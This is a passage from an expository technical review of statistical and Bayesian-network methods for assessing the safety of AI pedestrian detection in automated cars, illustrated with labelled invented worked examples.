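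De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore offer a second method based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow a known family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. Engineers fit such a curve to their most extreme cases and extrapolate. This method is better justified in the tail, but it uses only a small part of the data and is straightforward only for one parameter at a time.

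De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measured how much of real driving ten StreetWise categories describe. They used drone videos of six places on German motorways, covering more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the car under test and found over 200,000 scenarios. In 102,308 of these the car followed another vehicle at a steady speed, while 2,992 were cut-ins and 819 were merges into an occupied lane. The ten categories covered about 75% of all moments. In the rest, no other vehicle matched any category, and adding a category for having no vehicle ahead raised the coverage to 100%.

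Full coverage is easy to achieve with vague categories. The team points out that "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" together cover every moment of every drive. Full coverage of these videos would also provide no information about pedestrians, since the data contain only cars and trucks.

In 2024, StreetWise could automatically recognise dozens of scenario categories, which covered most motorway situations but fewer of those in cities. TNO has also described 67 categories for Singapore's roads. For the braking car, such a database could show how often people step into the road and how far away they are. It stores objects and movements but no camera images, so the engineers would need other evidence of how often glare or spray hides those people from the detector.

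### Frequency and severity

A test that follows the operational profile exactly gives an accurate average, but it spends most of its effort on easy cases and counts every failure equally. Risk depends on how often something happens and on how much harm it does. De Gelder and colleagues calculate the risk of a scenario category C as

Risk(C) = E[n] · ∫ p(I(S)) · R(S) · p(S | C) dS

E[n] is the exposure. R(S) is 1 if a simulation of scenario S ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and p(I(S)) is the chance that the collision causes a given degree of injury. The integral averages these over all scenarios in the category, weighted by how likely each one is. Adding up the risks of all categories gives an upper limit on the car's risk, because overlapping categories count some collisions twice.

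The following invented figures for the braking car show why both parts matter:

| How the pedestrian appears | Encounters per 10,000 hours | Collisions per encounter | Serious injuries per collision | Serious injuries per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.01 |
| At dusk in the rain | 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 30% | 0.03 |
| From behind a van | 100 | 1 in 100 | 20% | 0.20 |

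People who step out from behind vans make up 0.2% of encounters and account for more than 80% of the serious injuries. A tester who draws encounters at random would see one about every 520 draws. Testers usually address this with importance sampling, in which they test dangerous cases more often than they occur and give each result a correspondingly smaller weight. The final figure still refers to real traffic, provided the engineers know the true frequencies.

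An assessor also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate of harm at each level of severity, applied separately to every type of scenario. These limits are easy to apply, but the total risk they allow depends on how the engineers divide traffic into scenario types. If they split "pedestrian from behind a van" into "from the left" and "from the right", each new type gets the full limit, and the car is allowed to injure twice as many people.

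### Kinds of event nobody has recorded

The greatest difficulty is completeness. According to de Gelder and colleagues, it is not unusual to encounter a new kind of scenario after millions of kilometres, because a few kinds make up most driving and many rare kinds make up the rest. Plain relative frequencies give every unrecorded kind a probability of zero.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes how Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, while trying to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. They divided the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose engineers record 10,000 encounters and sort them into kinds, and 12 kinds, such as a man carrying a mattress or a child on a pony, occur exactly once. The chance that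 the next encounter is of a new kind is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

The reason is that any of the 10,000 encounters could have been the last to arrive. For 9,988 of them, the rest of the record contains another of the same kind. The other 12 are the only ones of their kind, so each would have been new if it had arrived last. The next encounter should therefore be new about 12 times in 10,000. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general result, which also covers the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind seen once, twice or any other number of times.

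A 0.12% chance is not negligible. A car with 50 encounters a day would have an unrecorded kind of encounter about every 17 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 60 a day.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but recorded traffic often violates this assumption. If a recording car gets stuck beside a carnival parade, it may log 40 people in costume within an hour. The car came across only one parade, but the record shows a common kind with 40 examples and no singletons, so the estimate will be too low. Counting trips or days instead of encounters helps, but it leaves far fewer observations.

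The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from kinds never seen to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and applies it to wearable motion sensors. The data were 1,533 five-second recordings from two people. Sorted by activity alone, these fell into 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. With each step, a larger share of use fell into kinds with too few examples, though the recordings were the same.

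Pal and colleagues sorted another set of sensor data into still finer kinds and found that about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak evidence for that, because a different choice of kinds or a larger record would have changed either figure. The more useful finding is that the figures depend on how the kinds are chosen, so an assessor who reads that only 0.12% of encounters will be new should ask how coarse the kinds were.

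The method is least reliable for rare and severe events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that the standard results apply only to the total probability of everything unseen. They don't identify the unseen events, so the 0.12% could consist entirely of harmless events or include a situation in which the car kills someone. The estimate is also imprecise at this scale. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations, which for 10,000 encounters means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. That worst case occurs when a large share of all encounters is new. With only 12 singletons, the typical error is nearer 0.04 points, which is still a third of the estimate. If every kind on record had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which would not be credible.

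More data would help, but no single organisation can record every country in every season. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that let users search many scenario databases from one place. Pooling data adds more kinds of scenario but can distort their frequencies. For example, some recorders save data only when the driver brakes hard, so adding their files to ordinary recordings without correction would make emergencies look more common than they are. De Gelder and colleagues warn that estimating unbiased distributions from mixed sources takes additional work.

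### Defining the environment by drawing from it

An assessor can avoid listing all the variables by defining the environment as a procedure for drawing random cases. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose this in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper responding to the draft of the EU's AI Act. They ask for a description of the application precise enough that independent experts would agree on how to draw a random case from it, minimum performance levels derived from a risk analysis, and a test on independent random cases that did not influence the training.

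Their example is a kitchen knife. The intended purpose "cutting vegetables" can't be tested as stated. But a tester can choose households and meals at random and measure the probability that the knife fails to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The failure rate would probably differ in commercial kitchens or in China.

For the braking car, the procedure might be to pick a random car of the same type, a random hour in which somebody drove it last year and a random pedestrian encounter within that hour. A sample drawn this way contains parades, ponies and low sun in the proportions in which they occur, even if no engineer thought of them. This is an advantage over an ontology, which contains only what people put into it.

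Random testing requires many cases, however. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number. Suppose the system may fail at most once in 1,000 cases and actually fails half as often. Demonstrating that it meets the limit, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, takes about 31,500 random cases. If the limit is one in a million, it takes about 31.5 million. Testers cannot stage that many encounters with pedestrians, so they turn to simulation, which contains only the variables somebody programmed. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic cases and extra samples from critical regions if precise mathematical arguments support them.

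They firmly reject fixed test sets for certification. Once developers know which cases decide whether they can sell a product, information about those cases leaks into training, and the score no longer predicts performance elsewhere. For the same reason, Wiesbrock's idea of reweighting old test results works only if the developers have not tuned the system on those tests.

The two proposals differ on training data. Wiesbrock wants it to mirror the operational profile, because unbalanced data can distort what the system learns. Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that representative training data ensures fairness, since training examples do not all affect the result equally. They would let developers oversample difficult cases or invent new ones, and would judge only the finished system. Their position is more practical for an assessor. Training the detector on thousands of extra pedestrians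 at dusk departs from the profile but may well make the car safer, and a test on random cases would show whether it did.

### Environments that shift and react

All these methods assume there is a distribution to estimate. Critics can object that an open environment has no fixed distribution, since cities add cycle lanes and electric scooters appear. Nessler and colleagues describe mismatches between a system's training data and the data it receives in use as an unsolved problem for certification. Their method is mainly for "locked" systems, which do not change after the assessment. They also admit that random samples do not predict what happens when people deliberately search for inputs that produce a particular output, as chatbot users do.

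The environment also reacts to the system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that exposure cannot be independent of the automated car, whereas TNO's case study estimated it from recordings of experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. Recordings made before the car existed cannot show how other road users respond to it. For example, an automated car that leaves long gaps may invite more cut-ins than the human drivers met, and pedestrians may step out more often if they learn that it always stops.

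The usual reply is that developers can narrow the boundary and monitor it. A shuttle that runs on one route at 20 km/h meets fewer kinds of event than a car that drives anywhere, and engineers can record that route in every season. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle actually meets. The danger arises when the vehicle drives in conditions that it was not designed for or that nobody has described. Monitoring in service can detect these encounters so that engineers can extend the database or restrict the vehicle. A later section discusses how well this works.

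This reply works well for the shuttle but less well for products whose appeal is that they go everywhere, because each restriction makes them less useful. The vehicle must also notice when it leaves its ODD. If the limit is "light rain", the car needs a sensor that can tell light rain from heavy, and the A320 accident at Warsaw showed what can happen when a sensed condition differs from the real one. Even with a narrow boundary, the probabilities describe a particular place and period, and an assessor should record both.

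### Work as people actually do it

In a hospital, the staff are the most important part of the environment, and event counts describe their work poorly. Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is what the procedures describe, from work-as-done, which is what people do when a colleague is ill, a bed is missing and two alarms sound at once. A developer who models the procedures may estimate probabilities that fit work-as-imagined but are wrong for the real ward.

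The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a guide for developers of medical AI, says that most developers define the operating environment very narrowly. For a breast cancer screening program, for example, the input is mammograms and the output is a likelihood of cancer. The guide suggests treating the whole clinical system as the environment, including the staff and their other tools, and describing it with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by safety researcher Erik Hollnagel.

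An analyst using FRAM divides the work into functions, such as "measure blood sugar" or "hand over to the night shift", and describes what each function needs, what it produces and what controls its timing. The analyst then examines how each function varies from day to day and how variation in one affects the others. According to the method's principles, people constantly adjust their work because they are short of time and information. These adjustments usually succeed and sometimes fail, so success and failure have the same source. Several ordinary variations can also coincide and produce a large effect, the "resonance" in the method's name, even though nobody made a serious mistake.

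York's example is an autonomous infusion pump that controls the blood sugar of patients in intensive care by giving insulin. A narrow assessment would check whether the pump keeps blood sugar within limits. With FRAM, the analyst also looks at how the pump communicates with nurses, doctors and the electronic patient record. Suppose a nurse usually reduces the insulin before a patient goes for a scan, because the tube feeding will stop. If the pump now sets the dose and has no information about the scan, it may keep giving insulin to a patient who is no longer being fed. The pump may detect the falling blood sugar soon enough if the scan is on time, but if a delayed scan coincides with a shift change, it may be a long time before anyone notices.

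FRAM has no built-in way to estimate how often this will happen, and two analysts may draw different maps of the same ward. It is more useful for finding variables than for estimating them. After the analysis, the developers know to record how often and for how long feeding stops, and how quickly staff enter the interruption into the pump. None of these would appear in a dataset of blood sugar readings and insulin doses.

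## Tracing how conditions affect the AI's decisions with a Bayesian network

Engineers may know that one in 20 pedestrian encounters happens in fog, but they still have to work out how many pedestrians the car will miss because of it. Fog reduces the contrast between a person and the background, so the camera records a fainter outline, which the detector misses more often. TNO is developing a method that calculates the effect of each step.

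### The parts of TNO's method

Paardekooper and Borth build a fitness-for-purpose model from three parts. A probabilistic model of the ODD, based on scenario data, gives the frequency of each condition. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the AI lists the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. A model of the information flow describes how facts about the world reach the system's decisions, for example how light passes through the lens to form an image, which leads to a detection. According to TNO's *Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated driving systems*, the information-flow model connects the other two, so that engineers can evaluate the whole system in each scenario.

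Engineers have used FMEA on hardware for decades. A valve can stick open or stick closed, and the analysis records what happens to the machine in each case. A neural network has no moving parts to stick, so an FMEA of the AI can start from the wrong outputs it may produce. A few invented entries for the braking car's pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Failure of the detector | Possible cause | Effect on the car |
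|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Low contrast in fog | Does not brake |
| Detects a pedestrian only at 15 metres | Scratched lens | Brakes too late and, from 50 km/h, hits the person at about 32 km/h |
| Places a pedestrian on the kerb instead of in the lane | Misaligned camera | Does not brake |
| Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Reflection in a shop window | Brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |

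Such a list treats failures one at a time. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis supported by the car supplier Bosch, Adee (2023) points out that FMEA assumes single failures. Fault tree analysis, another standard method, assumes that the basic causes are independent. On the road, light rain, dusk and a slightly scratched lens may be harmless separately but hide a person when they coincide. The information-flow model must be able to combine such conditions.

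Paardekooper and Borth write that their paper "only provides an outline" of a methodology, and they point to the research that is still needed. The paper appeared in a journal issue on the safety of AI-based systems. In *Letter from the Guest Editors* (van Schijndel, Sciarretta and colleagues, 2024), the issue's four editors, two of them from TNO, describe methods for validating such systems as "in their early stages only".

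The fullest published example is a network for a car's camera in *Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026), which was presented at a European conference on system health. It builds on *Fitness Assessment of AI-Based Systems* (Borth, De Oliveira Filho and van der Ploeg, 2024), which widened the engineering notion of a healthy system to mean one that runs no unnecessary risks, suits the context it operates in and has sound information flows. A car can therefore be unhealthy even if no part is broken. For example, an unchanged car becomes less fit if people start riding unicycles to work and its detector's training data included none.

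### How engineers build the network

Borth and colleagues represent the information flow as a Bayesian network, the kind of graph that Wiesbrock uses to describe the environment, but theirs also covers the system itself. Rain, fog and scratches on the lens affect image contrast, and digitising and enhancing the image can add noise. Contrast and noise then affect whether the neural network detects a pedestrian. Other variables describe the onboard computers and the image quality that the detector needs. The published network is an extract from a larger one that also covers other sensors, image sharpness and objects that hide the pedestrian.

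Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Multiplying the right entries from the variables' probability tables gives the probability of any complete situation. For a network with only three variables, in which weather affects contrast and contrast affects detection, the rule is

P(weather, contrast, detection) = P(weather) · P(contrast | weather) · P(detection | contrast)

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor does not include the weather because the graph has no arrow from weather to detection. Leaving that arrow out means assuming that fog harms the detector only by reducing contrast.

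Engineers can take some of the tables from physics. In uniform daytime fog, for instance, contrast falls with distance d as

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast close up and β describes how thick the fog is. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian with a contrast of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 close up would then have about 33 at a distance of 20 metres and 18 at 40 metres.

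No formula of this kind exists for the detector, so Borth and colleagues measure its behaviour in experiments. They use CARLA, an open simulator of city driving, in which they can place a pedestrian, change the weather and observe whether the detector finds the person. They also use Virtual KITTI 2, a set of computer-generated copies of real street recordings. Both sources give the exact position of every pedestrian, which the engineers need to count misses. However, the images are artificial, and a detector may respond differently to real fog.

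Large networks would take too long to draw from scratch for each product. In *Probabilistic Health and Mission Readiness Assessment at System-Level* (2019), Borth and Barbini describe software that assembles them from a library of ready-made pieces, following the machine's schematics. The probabilities come from experts and past operating data, and a physics simulation fills the gaps. They tried this on a cooling system to predict whether it could complete its next task, which matters for a ship that cannot easily come in for repairs. Building networks from pieces also helps with cars, because engineers who fit a better camera can replace the camera's probability tables and keep most of the others.

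### A worked example

The following invented figures let us use the three-variable network to make a prediction. Of the pedestrians a car encounters in a certain town, 80% appear in clear weather, 15% in rain and 5% in fog. Image contrast is adequate with probability 0.99 in clear weather, 0.90 in rain and 0.50 in fog. The detector finds the pedestrian with probability 0.995 if the contrast is adequate and 0.70 if it is not.

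In fog, half the images have adequate contrast and half do not, so the probability of a miss is

0.50 · 0.005 + 0.50 · 0.30 = 0.1525

The same calculation for the other kinds of weather, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the overall result:

| Weather | Share of encounters | Pedestrians missed in this weather | Misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.8% | 64 |
| Rain | 15% | 3.5% | 52 |
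| Fog | 5% | 15.3% | 76 |
| All | 100% | 1.9% | 192 |

The car misses 1.9% of pedestrians, and fog accounts for about 40% of the misses although only 5% of encounters happen in fog. If the developers exclude fog from the ODD, the remaining misses are 116 in 9,500 encounters, or 1.2%, provided the car stops driving in fog.

The same car then goes to a town by a river, where 60% of encounters happen in clear weather, 15% in rain and 25% in fog. The miss rate rises to 4.8% with the same camera and detector. A laboratory that tested the detector on random images from the first town would have reported a success rate of 98.1%. That score would be correct, but, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, nobody could calculate the second town's 95.2% from it alone.

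The network can also help engineers decide what to improve. Contrast is inadequate in 4.8% of the first town's images, and three quarters of the misses occur in them. Halving the detector's miss rate on images with adequate contrast would lower the overall miss rate only from 1.9% to 1.7%. Halving the miss rate on images with inadequate contrast would lower the overall rate to 1.2%, the same as excluding fog would, and the car could still drive in all weathers.

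### Working back from misses to causes

Engineers can use the same tables in the opposite direction through Bayes' rule. If H is a possible cause and e is the evidence, then

P(H | e) = P(e | H) · P(H) / P(e)

Knowing that a pedestrian was missed in the first town raises the probability that it was foggy from 5% to 0.1525 · 0.05 / 0.0192, or about 40%.

When an outcome has more than one possible cause, evidence for one cause can make another less likely. Suppose that 2% of cars have a scratched lens, and that scratches raise the chance of poor contrast from 1% to 20% in clear weather and from 50% to 70% in fog. If a car records an image with poor contrast on a clear day, the probability that its lens is scratched rises from 2% to 29%. In fog, the same image raises it only to about 3%, because fog alone often causes poor contrast. Replacing the lens after every such image would therefore mostly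 replace undamaged lenses.

A single miss is weak evidence, since even a healthy detector sometimes fails. Borth and colleagues therefore also enter rates, such as "the detector succeeded 90% of the time", which statisticians call soft evidence. They mention production printers as another use. If a printer ejects an unusually large share of its sheets, the cause may be wrong data about the paper or a unit that fails to bring the sheets to the right temperature and moisture. That unit may be faulty, or the building may be too damp, which puts the printer outside its operational domain, as fog can do to a car.

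What a rate implies depends on what the engineers hold fixed. Suppose that the car in the example starts to miss 10% of pedestrians. If the detector still behaves as in its table, the share x of poor images has to satisfy

0.30 · x + 0.005 · (1 − x) = 0.10

so about 32% of the images must now be poor. Alternatively, the engineers can apply Bayes' rule to each encounter separately. In the original network, 75% of misses and 3.4% of detections involve a poor image, which for the new rate gives 0.10 · 75% + 0.90 · 3.4%, or about 11%. This second calculation allows for the detector itself having got worse. Both are legitimate, but they differ by a factor of three, so a diagnosis from soft evidence needs a statement of which rule produced it.

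In their main diagnostic example, Borth and colleagues start from a detection rate that is too low. They also enter into the network that the rain is within the ODD, that the lens has no severe scratches and that the detector normally works once contrast reaches 20 on a 0–100 scale. The network then calculates that more than 53% of the input flow fails to meet the expected signal-to-noise ratio, which suggests a problem with the lens or the signal processing. Noise is the main suspected cause, because the rain would not lower contrast enough to matter and a hardware glitch is unlikely.

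The authors stress that this result depends on the threshold of 20. It came from their experiments and applies only to that detector. If the detector needed a contrast of 40 instead, the same evidence could lead engineers to repair a working camera.

They therefore also use the network to examine the detector. They enter the observed contrast and noise, along with the weather, and check whether poor images can explain the missing detections. If so, the detector is probably functional and the rest of the system is not supplying good enough images. Otherwise, the problem is likely to lie in the AI. In the published example, a contrast of 25 should always have been sufficient, but the network gives a likelihood of about 60% that it is not. Either the detector needs better images than it should, or its training left out some of the people now in its environment, such as children. Tests on the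 required image quality could rule out the first explanation.

This diagnosis works by elimination, so its reliability depends on how complete the graph is. If people on this road are hard to detect because they cross in dense groups, and the graph has no variable for crowding, the calculation will attribute the difficulty to the AI's fitness. That result may still be useful, but retraining the detector on pictures of children would not help.

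### Working without ground truth

In the example, somebody knew that the car had missed 10% of pedestrians. On a public road, nobody counts the people the car fails to detect, so if it reports ten pedestrians, there may have been ten or 13. Engineers call the correct answer the ground truth, and Borth and colleagues propose two ways to manage without it.

One method is to compare the number of detections with the number engineers expect. On a stretch of road where a car usually meets eight to ten pedestrians, it may detect only four because a bus hid the others or because fewer people were out. If pedestrians appear independently and average nine per trip, there will be four or fewer on about one trip in 18. Over 100 trips, however, the expected total is 900, and chance alone will rarely move it by more than 60. A total of 700 would mean that either the street or the car has changed. Data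 from other cars on the same street can help engineers tell which, because all the cars should detect fewer people if the street has emptied.

The other way is faster and works inside a single car. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 metres. The person was presumably also there a moment earlier, when the car was 20 metres away. If the detector often misses pedestrians at 20 metres in good weather, when the network predicts it should detect them, something is wrong. The car only needs to keep a brief record of its movements and the detector's confidence in each frame. Engineers can use this record to reconstruct the detection rate at each distance and compare it with the rate the network predicts.

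This check works only for people whom the car eventually detects. If the detector never recognises a person in a wheelchair at any distance, the statistics omit that person and the reconstructed rates look excellent. Comparing the camera with another sensor, which the authors also suggest, can reveal such cases if the other sensor does not share the weakness. Counting over many trips would reveal them only if people in wheelchairs made up a noticeable part of the expected total.

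### Wear, seasons and updates

A car that passes its assessment in May could be less fit in November. In the TNO interview *Paving the way for safe Autonomous Driving with Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), Michael Borth distinguishes between software bugs, physical degradation and changes in the outside world. All three can lower the detection rate, but each calls for a different response.

They can also hide each other. Borth and colleagues give the case of a lens that deteriorates just as the weather improves. In the worked example, suppose that wear lowers the chance of adequate contrast to 97% in clear weather, 80% in rain and 35% in fog. The weather changes with the seasons as follows:

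| Season | Clear / rain / fog | Misses with a sound lens | Misses with a worn lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% / 15% / 5% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Summer | 90% / 9% / 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Autumn | 65% / 20% / 15% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

If the lens wears out between spring and summer, the miss rate goes from 1.9% to 2.0%, and a technician who watches only that figure will see nothing unusual. In autumn the rate jumps to 5.1%. With the network, the technician can compare the summer figure with the 1.2% that a sound lens would produce in summer weather, and might find the damage months earlier.

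To predict wear, the authors start with a diagnosis of the lens's present state and project it forward with a formula such as

D(t) = D₀ + k · tⁿ

Here D₀ is the present degradation, k is the rate of wear and n describes its course over time, with n = 1 for steady wear. The projected state enters the network as a probability distribution, since nobody knows it exactly, and the weather is set to that of the coming season. The network then gives the expected performance, and can also show the conditions in which the worn system would fail and how likely they are. An operator can use these results to decide whether to replace a camera before the autumn or keep using a scratched one where the scratches do no harm. A conventional estimate of the lens's lifetime would treat both cars alike.

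A wear forecast assumes that the system otherwise stays the same, but engineers planning an update want to predict the effect of changing it. This takes more care, because observing a condition does not always tell them what would happen if they caused it. For example, moving windscreen wipers are a sign of rain, but switching them on does not make it rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced an operator, written do(x), for calculating the effect of an intervention. Engineers remove the arrows leading into the variable they want to set, fix its value and recalculate everything downstream. For bigger changes, such as a new camera or detector, they replace the part of the network that describes that component.

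To show how this could work for the AI, Borth and colleagues compared detectors from YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, at 223 locations in CARLA, with pedestrians about 20 metres away. They scored the detectors by intersection over union, the area that the detector's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. A larger, slower version of YOLO performed significantly better. Engineers can use data like this to fill in a new detection table and calculate whether the whole car would meet expectations after the update. They first have to decide how well a box must fit to count as a detection, and they need data for more than one distance.

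Suppose a larger detector finds 99.8% of pedestrians in good images and 85% in poor ones. The miss rate falls from 1.9% to 0.9% in the first town and from 4.8% to 2.4% in the foggier one. But at 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres further for each extra tenth of a second the detector needs. The car in the original braking example stopped about 4 metres short of the pedestrian, so a delay of 0.3 seconds would use up almost all of that margin. The information-flow model has to include the timing of information as well as its quality, or it will overstate the benefit of the update.

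Borth says in the interview that validation is too cumbersome to repeat in full for every software release. A modular network could reduce the work, since the tables for weather and lenses stay the same when the detector changes. The reduction is smaller than this suggests if the detector's behaviour changes in ways that its table cannot express. For example, a retrained detector might do better at every level of contrast but worse on people carrying umbrellas, and only new experiments with umbrellas would reveal the problem.

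### Finding causes that the experts left out

Researchers at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern have built similar networks from real sensor data. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, studied lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They mounted four lidars on the roof of a car and collected about 20,000 labelled instances, mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. Two experts drew the graph, which connects weather, road condition, illumination, reflections, hidden objects and partly visible objects to the detector's misses.

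The probabilities then came from counting. If u is a combination of causes and x is an outcome, the estimate is

P(x | u) = (number of cases with both u and x) / (number of cases with u)

The team divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own tables. As expected, the lidar system detected more near the car than far away. It also missed slightly more in front of the car and to its right, which an overall score would not show.

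Counting real cases avoids the doubts about simulated fog, but it takes a lot of data. The area of 280 by 100 metres is divided into 140 cells, so each cell has on average about 140 instances to share among all the combinations of causes. If a combination occurs once in a cell and the lidar system happens to miss the object, the estimated miss rate is 100%. This makes simulation attractive for rare conditions, and TNO's choice of artificial images understandable despite their weaknesses.

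The experts may also have left something out of the graph. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a way to look for missing causes. For each object in a set of test data, they look up the probability that the network gives to the observed outcome. They calculate the share of outcomes in the training data that were at least as improbable. If this share is very small, say below 5%, the outcome counts as surprising. If more than 5% of the outcomes in a scene are surprising, the experts examine the scene for something missing from the graph.

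A surprise can also come from the data, as in one scene that showed cars loaded on a trailer and had mistakes in its labels. In other cases the experts may find nothing and attribute the result to chance. When they propose a new cause, they add it to the graph, learn the tables again and check whether fewer scenes are surprising. Adee used this procedure to add traffic density. Dense traffic can lead to misses directly and can also hide cars behind one another, so a network without it may overstate how many misses hidden cars cause.

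The procedure reduces the problem of missing variables but cannot eliminate it. The test needs scenes in which the unknown cause had an effect, experts who notice it, and labels from which to learn its probabilities. Adee distinguishes the randomness of events, a lack of knowledge about known quantities, and complete ignorance of some cause. Adee concludes that such complete ignorance can never be ruled out entirely in an open environment.

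### Where the predictions can go wrong

A missing arrow can make the network wrong in the comparisons engineers built it for, even if every variable is in the graph and the network's predictions match experience in one place. The worked example assumes that fog affects detection only through contrast. Suppose that fog also blurs outlines, so that the detector finds only 55% of people in poor foggy images but 86% in other poor images. In the first town, these rates average to the 70% in the table, so the network's overall predicted miss rate of 1.9% is exactly right and a check there would confirm it. In the foggier town, the network predicts a miss rate of 4.8%, but the true rate is 6.3%. The network also predicts a miss rate of 1.2% after excluding fog, when the true rate is about 0.8%.

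Errors in single entries are easier to examine. If the 50% chance of adequate contrast in fog is an expert's guess and the truth lies between 40% and 60%, the miss rate lies between 1.8% and 2.1% in the first town and between 4.1% and 5.5% in the foggier one. The guess affects the result much more in the foggier town, so the engineers need to measure there. A network with dozens of variables requires many such estimates, and experts can be wrong about several at once in the same direction.

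Borth and colleagues acknowledge that tiny differences in the input can change a neural network's answer even when the system is healthy. The detector may find a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another with the same contrast, noise and distance. The Bayesian network treats the outcome as chance with a known rate. That is reasonable for predicting how many people the detector will miss in a year, but it cannot explain why the detector missed a particular person in good light. It can also be misleading if the failures are clustered. A detector may find 99.5% of all pedestrians in good images, the rate given in the table, and still miss everyone in one kind of patterned coat. Braking also depends on how many frames in a row the detector misses, but the three-variable network does not represent time.

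It remains unclear whether the method predicts real performance. Borth and colleagues write that they use it to ensure the operational fitness of automated vehicles, but their paper does not compare the network's predictions with measured outcomes in vehicles. The diagnoses of noise and of an unfit detector show that the calculation can produce a sensible conclusion from the evidence entered. They cannot show how often such conclusions would be right, which would require testing the method on cars whose faults had been independently established.

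TNO now calls the approach "Fitness-for-Purpose (F4P) Analytics". In *Modeling Uncertainty in AI-Based Perception for Safer Autonomy*, a talk given in Stuttgart in June, Tiemann (2026) presented it as a way to connect triggering conditions, such as low sun, with the functional insufficiencies they expose. The SOTIF standard requires this connection but does not explain how to quantify it. According to the published summary, the talk would demonstrate the approach in verification, validation and risk assessment, but the summary contains no results. In *Safety assessment of automated driving*, TNO writes that it is still "constructing a detailed probabilistic model" of driving systems that depend on AI.

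## Modelling the feedback between a system and its surroundings

A Bayesian network can predict how often a detector will miss a pedestrian in fog, but a calculation that runs once from weather to detection leaves out what happens next. A car that misses someone in one camera frame takes another frame a fraction of a second later, and by then the car has moved. If it braked in the meantime, it is also going more slowly.

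Engineers call such an arrangement a closed loop. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, describe it with four equations. With words in place of their symbols, these are:

imageₜ = camera(worldₜ, noiseₜ)
reportₜ = perception(imageₜ)
commandₜ = controller(reportₜ)
worldₜ₊₁ = physics(worldₜ, commandₜ)

The subscript t marks the moment. For the braking car, the state of the world could be its speed and its distance from the pedestrian. The camera turns this state into an image, with some noise from weather and light. The perception software turns the image into a report, such as "pedestrian ahead", and the controller turns the report into a command. The last equation gives the new state of the world, which the camera turns into the next image.

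The car's decisions affect how well it perceives. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car captures about 11 frames over 15 metres. If it slows to 30 km/h because of fog, it captures 18 frames over the same distance, so it has more chances to detect someone even though the detector has not improved.

### Errors that last

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. The car has time for three frames before it must brake, and one detection is enough. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all three frames is

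0.05 · 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.0125%

Usually, though, whatever hid the person in one frame, such as glare or a lamp post, is still there in the next. If a miss persists to the next frame with probability 0.9, the chance becomes

0.05 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 4.05%

The second detector's failure rate is more than 300 times higher than the first's, yet a test on separate images would give both the same score of 95%. The failure rates differ because the first detector's misses last about one frame on average, while the second's last about ten. Extra time also helps the second detector much less. With ten frames instead of three, the first detector would fail about once in ten trillion encounters, while the second would still fail in 1.9% of them.

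Modellers can easily assume, without noticing, that detection errors in successive frames are independent. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) proposes a safety metric in which the probability of a collision is (1 − P)ᵐ, where P is the chance of detection in one frame and m is the number of frames before impact. If a detector's misses tend to last for several frames, this formula can greatly underestimate the probability of a collision. *PEM* (2023) lists factors that affect perception errors, including the object's position relative to the sensors, its size and material, and other objects in the way, and few of these factors change much in a tenth of a second.

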